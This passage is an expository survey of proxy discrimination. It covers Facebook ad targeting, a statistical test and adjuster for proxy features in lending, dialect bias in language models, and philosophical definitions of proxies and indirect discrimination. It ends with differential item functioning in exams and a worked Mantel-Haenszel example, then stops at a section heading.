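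Sapiezynski and colleagues do not believe that Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement. One of them, Alan Mislove, told ProPublica that the algorithm seemed to rely on characteristics that correlate with age or gender (*Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*, 2019). As outsiders, the researchers could not identify which ones. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which had represented plaintiffs against Facebook, called the findings "unfortunate but not unexpected" because the company still had vast amounts of other data about its users. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company had done more than others to prevent discrimination in ads.

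The experiment is from 2019, and the tool no longer exists. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging among other things that the tool discriminated by race and sex. The two sides settled at once, so no court ruled on the allegation. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of that year, and announced in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (Austin, 2022) that it would also retire the tool for employment and credit ads. Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, lists the original tool, Lookalike audiences, as unavailable for housing, employment and financial ads. Meta first tried deleting a list of fields, then withdrew this kind of matching for such ads altogether.

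### Testing features for group information

Lenders who want to avoid this problem usually screen out inputs that look like proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a stricter screen. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The screen measures a feature's proxy capacity, meaning how well someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from that feature alone. Common measures such as correlation average over everyone in the data, so they can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a small number of its members. The feature reveals almost nothing about most people, but a "yes" identifies a member with certainty, so a flexible model can treat those people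 differently.

To find these local pockets, Sharma's test divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten equal slices of the data, calculates the group's share of the people in each region, and keeps only the highest share. In a simulation where the group made up 20% of the records, Sharma compared that share with older measures on three artificial features, all strongly linked to the group. In the table below, AUC measures how well the whole feature separates members from non-members, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

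| Artificial feature | Highest group share in any region | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the feature | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Members concentrated in one pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value, found in 1% of records | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Correlation and AUC catch the first feature easily, but both would pass the one with the pocket.

The test flags a feature when its highest share reaches a threshold T. A single threshold for every group would be a mistake, because a small group rarely dominates any region. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times more common a value is among group members than among other people. If π is the group's share of the whole population, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person with that value belongs to the group:

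T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π), and therefore T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration. For a group that makes up half the population, T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%,

T = (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 ≈ 0.37.

So a feature counts as a proxy for the small group even if 63% of the people in the flagged region are not members. If the threshold had stayed at 0.95, the test would have required a value about 614 times more common in the small group than outside it.

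Sharma leaves the choice of B to each company and suggests calibrating it against features that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which differ between groups. The choice can decide whether a feature counts as a proxy. In census data on Californians' incomes, Sharma tested education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covered 11.7% of people. Among those without a high school diploma, the group's share was at least 29%. Education therefore counts as a proxy at B = 3, where the threshold is 28%, but not at B = 19, where it is about 72%.

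Lenders also seldom know their applicants' race and have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. These estimates distort the measured shares. If an estimator gives every member a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region that is really 95% members will appear to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the estimator relies on the feature being tested, so a lender that estimates race from addresses can't use the correction to test zip codes, the best-known proxy.

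Once the test has flagged a feature, a lender would normally delete it and lose whatever it added to the predictions. Sharma's alternative is a feature adjuster, a second model that changes the feature's value for each person. An adjuster for length of credit history, which can reveal age, might do something as simple as capping the longest histories. In general it works as follows:

1. The adjuster takes a person's other inputs, the ones that passed the test, and calculates a correction to add to the flagged feature.
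2. In training, it looks for corrections that lower the highest group share in any region, with a penalty for large changes. This step uses data on group membership.
3. When the lender scores a new applicant, the adjuster needs only the applicant's inputs, and the lending model receives the corrected value in place of the original.

At one setting, the adjuster cut the highest group share in the California data from 29% to 16%, close to the group's share of the population, and kept about three-quarters of the small accuracy gain from education.

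Both tools examine one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group together. In the earlier example with 60/40 features, each "yes" is only 1.5 times as common in group B as in group A, so every feature passes at B = 19. But the ratios for independent features multiply, so eight "yes" answers together are 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as common in group B. The adjuster can hide the group in one feature only by using group information in the others. It therefore makes a model's proxies less obvious, but the model may still be able to recover the group.

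### Group membership in text

A reviewer can at least read through a loan model's fixed list of inputs, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives free text. People's wording often reveals their background even when they never mention it. Researchers have mostly studied this with African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many Black Americans.

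In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical situations on the basis of dialect alone. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) highlights that the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the text mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training had apparently made the models' responses to the word "Black" more careful without changing their responses to the dialect.

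Those models are now several generations old, but *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found similar patterns in newer ones. It tested ten models with sentences that had the same meaning in different varieties of English. The models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than they did standard American English, and the stereotypes differed by variety. They did not penalize Standard Nigerian English as consistently, and in some contexts the pattern reversed. Standard Nigerian English has high prestige in Nigeria, but its speakers have the same nationality and race as Pidgin speakers, so the models may be reacting to a dialect's prestige rather than inferring race. In either case, a landlord's screening tool with this bias could disadvantage Black applicants. However, the experiment measured only the models'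 choice of adjectives and did not test how they would select tenants.

A model can also treat a dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probability six models gave to continuing a text in standard English or African American English. All six gave the standard continuation a higher probability, even when the text was in African American English. A multiple-choice version gave more mixed results. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 60% of the time after African American English, but Google's Gemma 3 matched the dialect 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 showed little preference in either setting. All three came out by early 2025, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

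The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In that study, the reward models often gave higher scores to text closer to white mainstream English.

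Text has no demographic column to delete. Sharma cites a 2025 argument by Anthis and colleagues that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, in part because they can infer a person's group from the text. Sharma suggests screening text in the same way as other inputs. A classifier would estimate how strongly a message reveals the writer's group, and a second system would remove the cues or rewrite the message in standard English before the language model received it. Researchers have not yet tested thoroughly whether such rewriting preserves what people meant.

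## When a neutral criterion counts as a proxy, and whether its use is wrong

A model can often infer group membership from neutral inputs, but that does not settle which inputs are proxies. Whether an input is a proxy matters because law and ethics restrict the use of race far more tightly than they restrict neutral decisions that happen to affect one race more. If zip code is a proxy for race, a bank that relies on it may have to defend itself as if it had relied on race. If it is not, a good business reason may be enough to justify using it.

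Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing definitions into three families: statistical, historical and intentional. She tests them on two imaginary cases:

- **Facebook support group.** The law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model never sees a genetic test, but it does take into account whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
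- **Unintentional redlining.** A bank trains a model on data without race, and the model uses zip codes to predict repayment. As a result, Black and Latino applicants are less likely than others to get loans.

Both cases plausibly involve proxies, but Hellman finds that each family of definitions misses at least one of them.

### Statistical definitions

The simplest statistical definition of a proxy, any feature that correlates with a protected attribute, is too broad. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test that predicts sickle cell anemia. The gene variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race. But the variant causes the disease, and the test's accuracy doesn't depend on that correlation, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

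Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, look instead at why a feature is useful. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice with a disparate impact whose usefulness comes at least partly from that impact. This can happen without bad intent when the protected attribute helps predict the target and the feature stands in for that attribute. To check for this, an analyst can add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the feature still improves predictions.

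Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because adding race to the model would not make membership less predictive. The same feature can therefore be a proxy for one protected attribute and only have a disparate impact on another.

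Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, restate the distinction in terms of causes. Women tend to drive more safely than men, and a car insurer with no direct measure of careful driving might use part-time work to predict claims. Part-time work is a proxy here because it is useful for indicating sex. A hiring model, by contrast, might estimate qualifications from the vocabulary in an application letter. If education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the model will put religious applicants at a disadvantage, but vocabulary is useful because it indicates education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this disparate impact without a proxy.

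Unintentional redlining is harder for them. Zip code would still predict repayment in a model that included race, because zip codes also reflect income and wealth. Hellman concludes that their definition does not cover the case. But she reads them as requiring that a proxy be useful *only* because of its link to the protected attribute, whereas they wrote "at least in part". The wording can change the answer. Return to the bank with 100 applicants from each group, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in Eastside, and suppose that default rates now vary by neighborhood as well as by group:

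| Default rate | Eastside | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% | 8% | 8 points |
| Group B | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| All applicants | 19.2% | 8.8% | 10.4 points |

Most of the difference between neighborhoods remains when the bank compares people from the same group, so neighborhood is not a proxy on the "only" reading. It is a proxy on the "at least in part" reading, because the other 2.4 points exist only because more of group B lives in Eastside. Prince and Schwarcz also require that neutral data cannot capture the group's predictive value more directly. If income explains why group B defaults more often within each neighborhood, a bank that records income can predict repayment without using neighborhood to stand in for the group.

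Sharma objects that this kind of definition makes a feature's status as a proxy depend on what the model predicts. A company could not draw up one list of proxies for all its models, and it would need outcome data before it could check any feature. That is a real inconvenience for anyone who screens features in bulk, but the sickle cell case suggests that the definition should take the target into account. A screen that measures only how well a feature reveals the group might flag the genetic test regardless of what the test is used for.

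The check can also mislead. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Together these two facts explain all the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all the variation and the other two explain none, which shows that they are proxies for divorce. Real software might not give such a clear result. Tschantz describes two features that always equal each other and the outcome. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, gives each of them half the weight, so either can look like a proxy for the other. Fagan's example has the same problem, since the bank's two facts predict default exactly as well as marital status does. To tell which is the proxy, an analyst has to know from some source other than the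 data that divorce leads people to change their names and close joint accounts.

### History and intention

According to Hellman, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out certain people because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group. Zip codes plausibly qualify, since past discrimination helps explain who lives where. Johnson does not require the feature to correlate with the group today, and she thinks theories of discrimination go wrong by focusing on correlation, as they usually do.

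This definition covers unintentional redlining but probably not the Facebook support group. People with a genetic disease would want to talk to others in the same position even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

The intentional definition comes from American constitutional law. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court ruled that the law would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. On this view, veteran status would be a proxy for sex only if legislators had chosen it to favor men.

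Neither of Hellman's cases involves such an intention. Hardly any machine-learning model would, since training selects whatever features predict the target. But the definition might cover a university that prefers applicants whose parents did not go to college because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman notes that American law has not settled whether such an intention is enough to create a proxy.

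| Definition | Facebook support group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (useful only through the protected attribute) | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Historical (picks people out because of past discrimination) | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional (chosen in order to select by group) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

### Revealing a group and using the information

Tschantz breaks the definitions into seven simpler relations, which can hold separately. For zip code and race in a lending model, the relations are:

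| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Zip code can predict race |
| Use | Zip code affects the score |
| Attribute unused | Race itself does not affect the score |
| Impact | Scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | Scores differ by race because the model uses zip code |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses zip code because zip code can predict race |
| Substitution | The model uses zip code because it does not use race |

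Prince and Schwarcz's definition describes a form of capacity-induced use. Such use often occurs together with substitution, but not always. Some training methods use every feature that correlates with the outcome, so they would give zip code some weight even if the data also included race.

Capacity alone is a weak basis for an accusation because it is so common and varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates strongly with a protected attribute in the United States but not in the world as a whole, and in Atlanta but not in the state of Georgia. An auditor who is free to choose the population can find a proxy almost anywhere. Some computer scientists count only features that the protected attribute might have caused, but this excludes obvious proxies. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills could favor applicants who are willing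 to gather shopping carts. Willingness to do this work and low medical bills both result from good health, and neither causes the other.

Weerts and colleagues likewise distinguish a model's ability to infer a trait from its use of that trait. A model that could infer skin color from face photographs does not necessarily use it to anyone's disadvantage. They also distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are combinations of features. For example, attendance at a former boys' school may reveal a person's sex only in combination with age.

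The 1994 US census contains an example of the local pockets that Sharma's test is meant to detect. Weerts and colleagues examined 48,842 of its records, which include each person's relationship to the householder. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are male, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "wife" are female. Yet relationship and sex score only 0.27 on a scale where 0 means that two fields are unrelated and 1 means that they are interchangeable, because other entries, such as "own child", reveal little about sex. A perfect match also does not always indicate a proxy. All 23 people from Laos in the data are Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small sample, and a country can have more than one ethnic group.

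The researchers looked for proxies so closely tied to a protected attribute that European courts would treat their use as direct discrimination, as they do when an employer rejects a woman for being pregnant. They conclude that courts seem to require, beyond a strong correlation, that the person would not have had the feature *but for* the protected attribute. Few of the weak clues in a browsing history would pass that test individually, and nobody yet knows how large a combination of them a court would accept.

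Tschantz doubts that researchers will find a single correct definition of proxy discrimination. The case for calling something proxy discrimination is stronger when more of the seven relations hold and when they hold more strongly. A researcher who tries to define it exactly and eliminate it will have to either adopt an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification.

### Why Hellman thinks the definition depends on moral questions

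Hellman agrees that all three families describe how people use the word, but she thinks the important question is when we should treat a decision based on a neutral feature *as if* it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on the purpose of the concept. If a club member signs a form allowing a friend to vote on her behalf, the friend is her proxy whether or not the two have anything in common. Voting rules require her consent because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Similarly, to define a proxy for discrimination, one has to know what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.

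Philosophers disagree about when a neutral criterion counts as a proxy and about whether using one is wrong. Discriminating against someone means treating her worse *because* of some trait, but "because" can refer to the decision-maker's reasons or to the causes of the decision. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor but unconsciously sees a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified and hires a white applicant instead. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination is about causes, but not if it is about reasons, since race was not one of his. The reasons view is compatible only with the intentional definition of a proxy, under which few models would contain one. The causes view is compatible with all three definitions.

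*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) addresses a problem for the causes view, which is how race can cause worse treatment if race is a social category made up partly of where people live, how others see them and what they earn. It is hard to imagine changing someone's race while holding all of that fixed. The paper models race as a high-level summary of more detailed features. Hellman thinks her approach makes the problem less pressing. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it makes no practical difference whether using a wheelchair is part of disability or a proxy for it, provided the employer faces the same burden of justification either way.

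Hellman takes the causes view. She also thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. For her, a neutral feature is therefore a proxy if it has a causal link to the protected attribute and using it expresses much the same message as using the attribute itself. A hiring model that marks down Wellesley graduates uses a proxy for sex, in her view, because everyone knows Wellesley is a women's college. Zip code in lending is a less clear case, but the history of redlining gives it a racial meaning. A preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to increase racial diversity, because it does not demean anyone the way a racial preference might.

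Hellman's account works best for features that people recognize. A score built from a hundred weak clues in a browsing history may correlate with race more strongly than zip code does, but the clues have no public meaning, so it is unclear what using them could express. Hellman does not discuss such a case, but on her account the score might contain no proxy. Anyone who objected to it would then have to rely on its disparate impact, which a company can usually justify more easily.

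### The case that an accurate criterion wrongs nobody

A criterion that isn't a proxy might still be wrong to use. Those who think that a good neutral criterion is beyond reproach can argue as follows:

1. The criterion concerns something that the decision-maker may properly care about, such as repayment.
2. It is accurate.
3. The decision-maker applies it to everyone in the same way.
4. A decision that meets these conditions wrongs nobody.
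5. If groups still fare differently, the injustice lies elsewhere, for example in schools or the job market, and the people responsible for it should put it right.

Insurers call their version of this argument actuarial fairness. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) describes it as the view that each customer's premium should match the insurer's expected losses as closely as possible, whatever the cause of the risk. Young men, including careful drivers, pay more for car insurance because young men as a group have more accidents. By the same logic, if racism makes Black people sicker and their treatment more expensive, they should pay more for health insurance.

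Relevance alone can't explain when using a criterion is wrong because, as Hellman points out, the law restricts the use of race and sex even where they help to predict an outcome. A defender of the relevance view can answer that protected attributes are special. Tschantz reports that Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole think the law bans rational uses of race partly to catch irrational ones, and partly because open use of race reinforces contempt for the group. Neither reason applies to an accurate proxy while it remains hidden, so Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn such proxies.

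That answer depends on what a particular ban is for. Prince and Schwarcz list other aims, including sharing risks across society and not discouraging people from doing valuable things. A ban on genetic information in insurance protects people with unlucky genes from paying more for coverage. A model that identifies the same people by their membership in a support group defeats this purpose as much as a genetic test would, and it may also discourage them from joining.

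### Compounding an earlier injustice

Accuracy is only a limited defense of a neutral criterion. Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways past injustice can affect data. Sometimes it makes the data inaccurate, as when arrest records overstate offending in a heavily policed neighborhood. Both sides can agree that better data would help there. In other cases, the injustice has changed people's lives, and the data describe the result correctly.

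Suppose an employer underpaid a woman for years because of her sex, so she has little savings, and people with little savings default more often. A bank that refuses her a loan is right about her risk and would have refused a man in the same position. But the refusal also makes her suffer a further loss because she was underpaid. Hellman argues that if an action would compound an injustice in this way, that is a reason against it.

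Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, draws the idea of compounding injustice from *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States* (1969). In that case, a federal appeals court considered a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Hellman quotes the court's view that such a system "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present". The court made an exception for effects that safety and efficiency require.

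Although the bank did not underpay anyone, Hellman thinks it must consider whether its own decision will make things worse. In an earlier draft, Hellman (2020) separates three things that past injustice might demand of people today: building fairer institutions, compensating victims, and taking care in how they deal with those victims. Compounding concerns the third, so the bank does not have to repair what the employer did. The bank's reason to avoid compounding the injustice is only one among others, and a high enough risk of default could outweigh it.

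It is harder to say whom the principle protects. A bank usually can't tell whether an applicant has little savings because an employer treated them unfairly or because they spent a lot on holidays. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* suggests that when the state uses sex to predict something, courts should ask why the correlation exists and presumptively forbid the practice if prior injustice is the likely reason. A similar rule for neutral features would be workable, but it would also protect people who had never suffered the injustice. Compounding also doesn't explain what is wrong with the Facebook case, since the applicants' genes aren't the result of an injustice.

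Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that a decision wrongs particular people by compounding an injustice in their past. He is more worried about patterns of inequality, because accurate predictions can keep whole groups in a lower position if good jobs and cheap loans go to people who already have advantages. In his view, this is bad whether or not anyone can trace a particular applicant's disadvantage to a particular injustice.

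### Subordination and unjustified burdens

*Faces of Inequality*, by the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, develops the concern about social position. Moreau thinks discrimination can be wrong for several reasons, including that it unfairly subordinates people, and she argues that both direct and indirect discrimination can do this. A rule can apply to everyone and still help to keep one group beneath another, so applying it equally does not answer the complaint.

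Kassam and Marino apply a similar idea to algorithms. They would judge an algorithm by whether its use increases or reduces racial stratification, not by whether some statistic is equal across groups. One of their examples, from the writer Cathy O'Neil, is a driver with a badly paid job and chaotic hours who has to commute through dangerous neighborhoods. An insurer that tracks the car will charge this driver more, and the higher price may accurately reflect the driver's risk. Drivers like this can least afford the extra cost, and because Black Americans are poorer on average, they pay it more often.

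An insurer might reply that it did not create racial inequality and that its premiums barely affect it. But many such decisions together make up the pattern, and if every insurer uses similar data, a driver cannot escape by switching to a competitor. A better objection is that the effects are hard to predict. A bank that lends more freely to a poor community may help people buy homes, or it may leave them with debts they can't repay. It is therefore important to find out how a model affects people's lives, which we can't learn from the accuracy of its predictions.

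A more modest complaint is that the burden a criterion places on a group is unjustified. Fagan illustrates this with a military example. An army could destroy a weapons factory with ordinary bombs and kill 100 civilians, or use precision missiles and kill 50. The missiles are the better choice whatever the commander's intentions. Similarly, a bank choosing between two lending models that predict repayment equally well should use the one without proxies. The defender's argument compares a criterion with the decision-maker's purpose, but not with other criteria that could have served that purpose.

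Defenders of accurate criteria could accept this without giving up much, since the alternative is no less accurate. They disagree with their critics about what to do when the alternative is less accurate. Fagan mostly leaves that question open, though he suggests that lawmakers could cap the use of proxies where the loss of accuracy is small. In such cases, the burden has to fall on someone, whether the bank, its other borrowers or the group that the current model disadvantages. The argument that an accurate criterion wrongs nobody assumes that the disadvantaged group should bear it, which critics dispute.

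### Whether indirect discrimination is discrimination, and whether it is unjust

Someone could accept any of these complaints and still think "discrimination" is the wrong word for them. If discrimination means treating people worse for reasons of race or sex, a bank that cares only about repayment has not discriminated. Eidelson's concern about patterns fits this view well, because it is a complaint about inequality and does not depend on how the bank treated anyone. The word is easier to defend on the causes view, since race may help cause a refusal by affecting where an applicant lives. Other philosophers regard indirect discrimination as a distinct kind of act, which can happen even if nobody has directly discriminated before.

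In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen offers three arguments that indirect discrimination, whatever we call it, is not unjust in itself.

One objection is that a disadvantage in a single benefit, such as a job or a loan, is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. The reply is that this condition rarely holds for legally protected groups. A Black applicant whom a bank refuses because of his zip code is also more likely to have gone to a poor school and to have trouble finding work. The objection does show that a disparity in one benefit would matter less in a society where such disadvantages did not accumulate.

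Another objection is that indirect discrimination is about group averages, whereas justice is about individuals. A bank could close the gap in approval rates by lending to the richest members of the disadvantaged group while doing nothing for the poorest. That is a good reason not to treat equal rates as the goal. But a difference in averages can be evidence that a rule wrongs individuals, and Hellman's principle describes one way a rule might do so.

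Finally, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that indirect discrimination could be unjust as such only if strict equality were the right theory of justice. Strict equality has a well-known problem called leveling down, because a bank could remove a racial gap in lending by refusing everyone, which would help nobody. But critics of neutral criteria need not accept strict equality. They can object that the bank could have avoided the disparity by using another model that predicts repayment just as well and lends to more people in the disadvantaged group, and refusing everyone would not meet that objection.

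## Test items and labels that work differently for different groups

A criterion can be relevant and apply to everyone in the same way, yet measure different things in different groups, as the high school diploma did in segregated North Carolina. Educational testers have looked for this problem in exam questions since the late 1960s. "Answered correctly" is about as neutral as a category can be, since a machine can score an exam without any information about the people who took it.

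### Equal ability, unequal chances

Testers call an exam question an item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, write this as

P(Y = 1 | θ, G = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | θ, G = b),

where Y = 1 is a correct answer, θ is the ability that the test is meant to measure and G is the group. The definition resembles that of label bias, with ability as the target and the answer as the label. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 paper by Janice Scheuneman.

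A 2019 algebra exam in New York State probably included a problem that worked differently for different groups. To solve it, students had to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three. A student learning English could be good at algebra and still get the problem wrong.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is not the same as a gap in average scores. If 40% of low-ability people and 80% of high-ability people answer an item correctly, whichever group they belong to, the group with a larger share of high-ability people will have a higher average score even though the item has no DIF.

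| | Low ability | High ability | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 100 people | 100 people | 60% |
| Focal group | 150 people | 50 people | 50% |

The focal group is the one that testers think an item might put at a disadvantage, and the reference group is the one they compare it with. The item has a ten-point gap between the groups but no differential item functioning (DIF), because the gap comes from a difference in ability. That difference may itself result from an injustice, such as worse schools, but rewriting the item would not remove the difference. Equal averages don't rule out DIF, because an item can lower the scores of a group that would otherwise have done better.

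Real figures are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of ability. In the 2025 exam report of the Florida Department of Financial Services, 57.0% of white candidates and 38.0% of African American candidates passed the state's health and life insurance licensing exams. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, but we can't tell from the pass rates whether any question had DIF. Suk and Lyu report that a well-known SAT math problem about basketball had the largest difference between boys and girls of any question on the 1987 test. That comparison did not match boys and girls on ability, so it can't establish DIF either, though critics often cite it as evidence of bias and may be right.

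Comparing people with the same total score can considerably change which test items appear to favor one group. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) examined a widely used physics test. When the researchers assumed that men and women had equal ability, most items looked somewhat harder for women. When they compared men and women with the same total score, eight items showed large differential item functioning (DIF), two of which favored women.

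### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The most common way to test for DIF comes from medical statistics. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to exams in the 1980s. The tester sorts people into ability levels, usually by total score, and counts each group's right and wrong answers at every level. Suppose the counts for one item are:

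| Ability | Reference, right | Reference, wrong | Focal, right | Focal, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

At low ability, the reference group's odds of a correct answer are 40 to 60 and the focal group's are 25 to 75, so the odds ratio is 2.0. At high ability it is about 2.7. The method combines the levels into a common odds ratio, α. For each level it multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong ones and divides by the number of people, then does the same with the groups swapped:

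α = (40 × 75/200 + 80 × 40/200) / (25 × 60/200 + 60 × 20/200) = 31 / 13.5 ≈ 2.30.

At equal ability, then, the reference group's odds of answering correctly are about 2.3 times the focal group's. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, converts this number to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 ln α = −2.35 × 0.831 ≈ −1.95.

A delta of zero means no DIF, and a negative value means that the item favors the reference group. ETS sorts items into three bands, which Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out as follows:

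| Band | Size of delta, ignoring the sign | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Below 1 | Or any size, if not significantly different from zero |
| B (intermediate) | At least 1 | Significantly different from zero, but falls short of C |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 | Significantly greater than 1 |

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and a delta of 1.5 to about 1.9.

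Because of the significance conditions, the band depends on how many people took the test. An item can fall to a lower band in a smaller sample because testers have less evidence that it works differently for the two groups, even though the item is no fairer. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of delta in the example is about 0.52, just small enough to put the item in band C at the usual 5% level. With the same percentages but 100 people per group, the item would fall to band B, and with 50 to band A.

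This matters most for small minorities. Maeda and Lu say a DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people per group for each item. They left out comparisons with fewer than 100 people, so they could compare Native American and white students on only 4,682 of their 42,180 items. Chance errors remain even with large samples. ACT, another test developer, warns in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that when testers flag only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags could be false alarms.

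### Regression and item-response models

The Mantel-Haenszel method can also miss DIF that changes direction. In the example, suppose that 60 people in the reference group and 75 in the focal group had answered correctly at high ability. The reference group would then have an advantage at low ability and the focal group an equal advantage at high ability, so α would be exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect this. The tester fits the equation

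log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG,

usually with the test score in place of θ. If β₂ is not zero but β₃ is, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every ability level, which testers call uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage varies with ability, and the DIF is nonuniform.

Item-response models estimate people's abilities and the items' properties together. In a common version, the log-odds of a correct answer are aθ + d, where θ is the person's ability, d describes how easy the item is, and a describes how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The tester lets a and d differ between groups and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The tester also needs some anchor items, which work the same way in both groups, to put the groups' abilities on one scale.

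### What a flagged item may be measuring

A flag shows that group membership and correct answers are associated among people of similar measured ability, but it doesn't show why. Suk and Lyu suggest asking about causes that someone could change. For example, we can ask how a girl would have answered the basketball question if she had had the exposure to sports that boys typically have. This is clearer than asking how she would have answered if she had been a boy, because it is unclear what that would mean.

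Test items sometimes work differently for different groups because of something unrelated to the subject, like the words "bicycle" and "tricycle" in an algebra exam. The cause can also be a legitimate part of the subject. If a math test is mostly algebra with a little geometry, and one group has had better geometry lessons, testers may flag the geometry items even though geometry belongs on the test.

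Maeda and Lu found signs that the second explanation is common. They studied items from English and math tests that students in grades 3 to 11 took in 20 US states and territories between 2013 and 2023. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text, then identified the words that most affected the predictions. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with items that favored girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with items that favored boys. Most of the meaningful words were ordinary terms from the two subjects. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. If so, those boys must do better on the rest of the test, but the DIF shows up in the writing items because there are fewer of them.

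This evidence is only suggestive. The model explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white students. Some of the words it picked out, such as "a" and "two", look like noise, and items with the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favor white students for no clear reason. The item writers had also followed guidelines meant to prevent bias, so obvious cases like the tricycle were probably rare.

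Testers still have to decide what to do with a flagged item. Deleting it may remove a source of bias but also leaves part of the subject untested (Wallin and Huang, 2026, *Differential Item Functioning*). Testers can instead keep the item and score it with different parameters for each group. This requires them to know and use each person's group, which the neutral-categories proposal forbids. Some items may need no action, because small differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the total score, although those in the same direction add up.

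### The Golden Rule settlement

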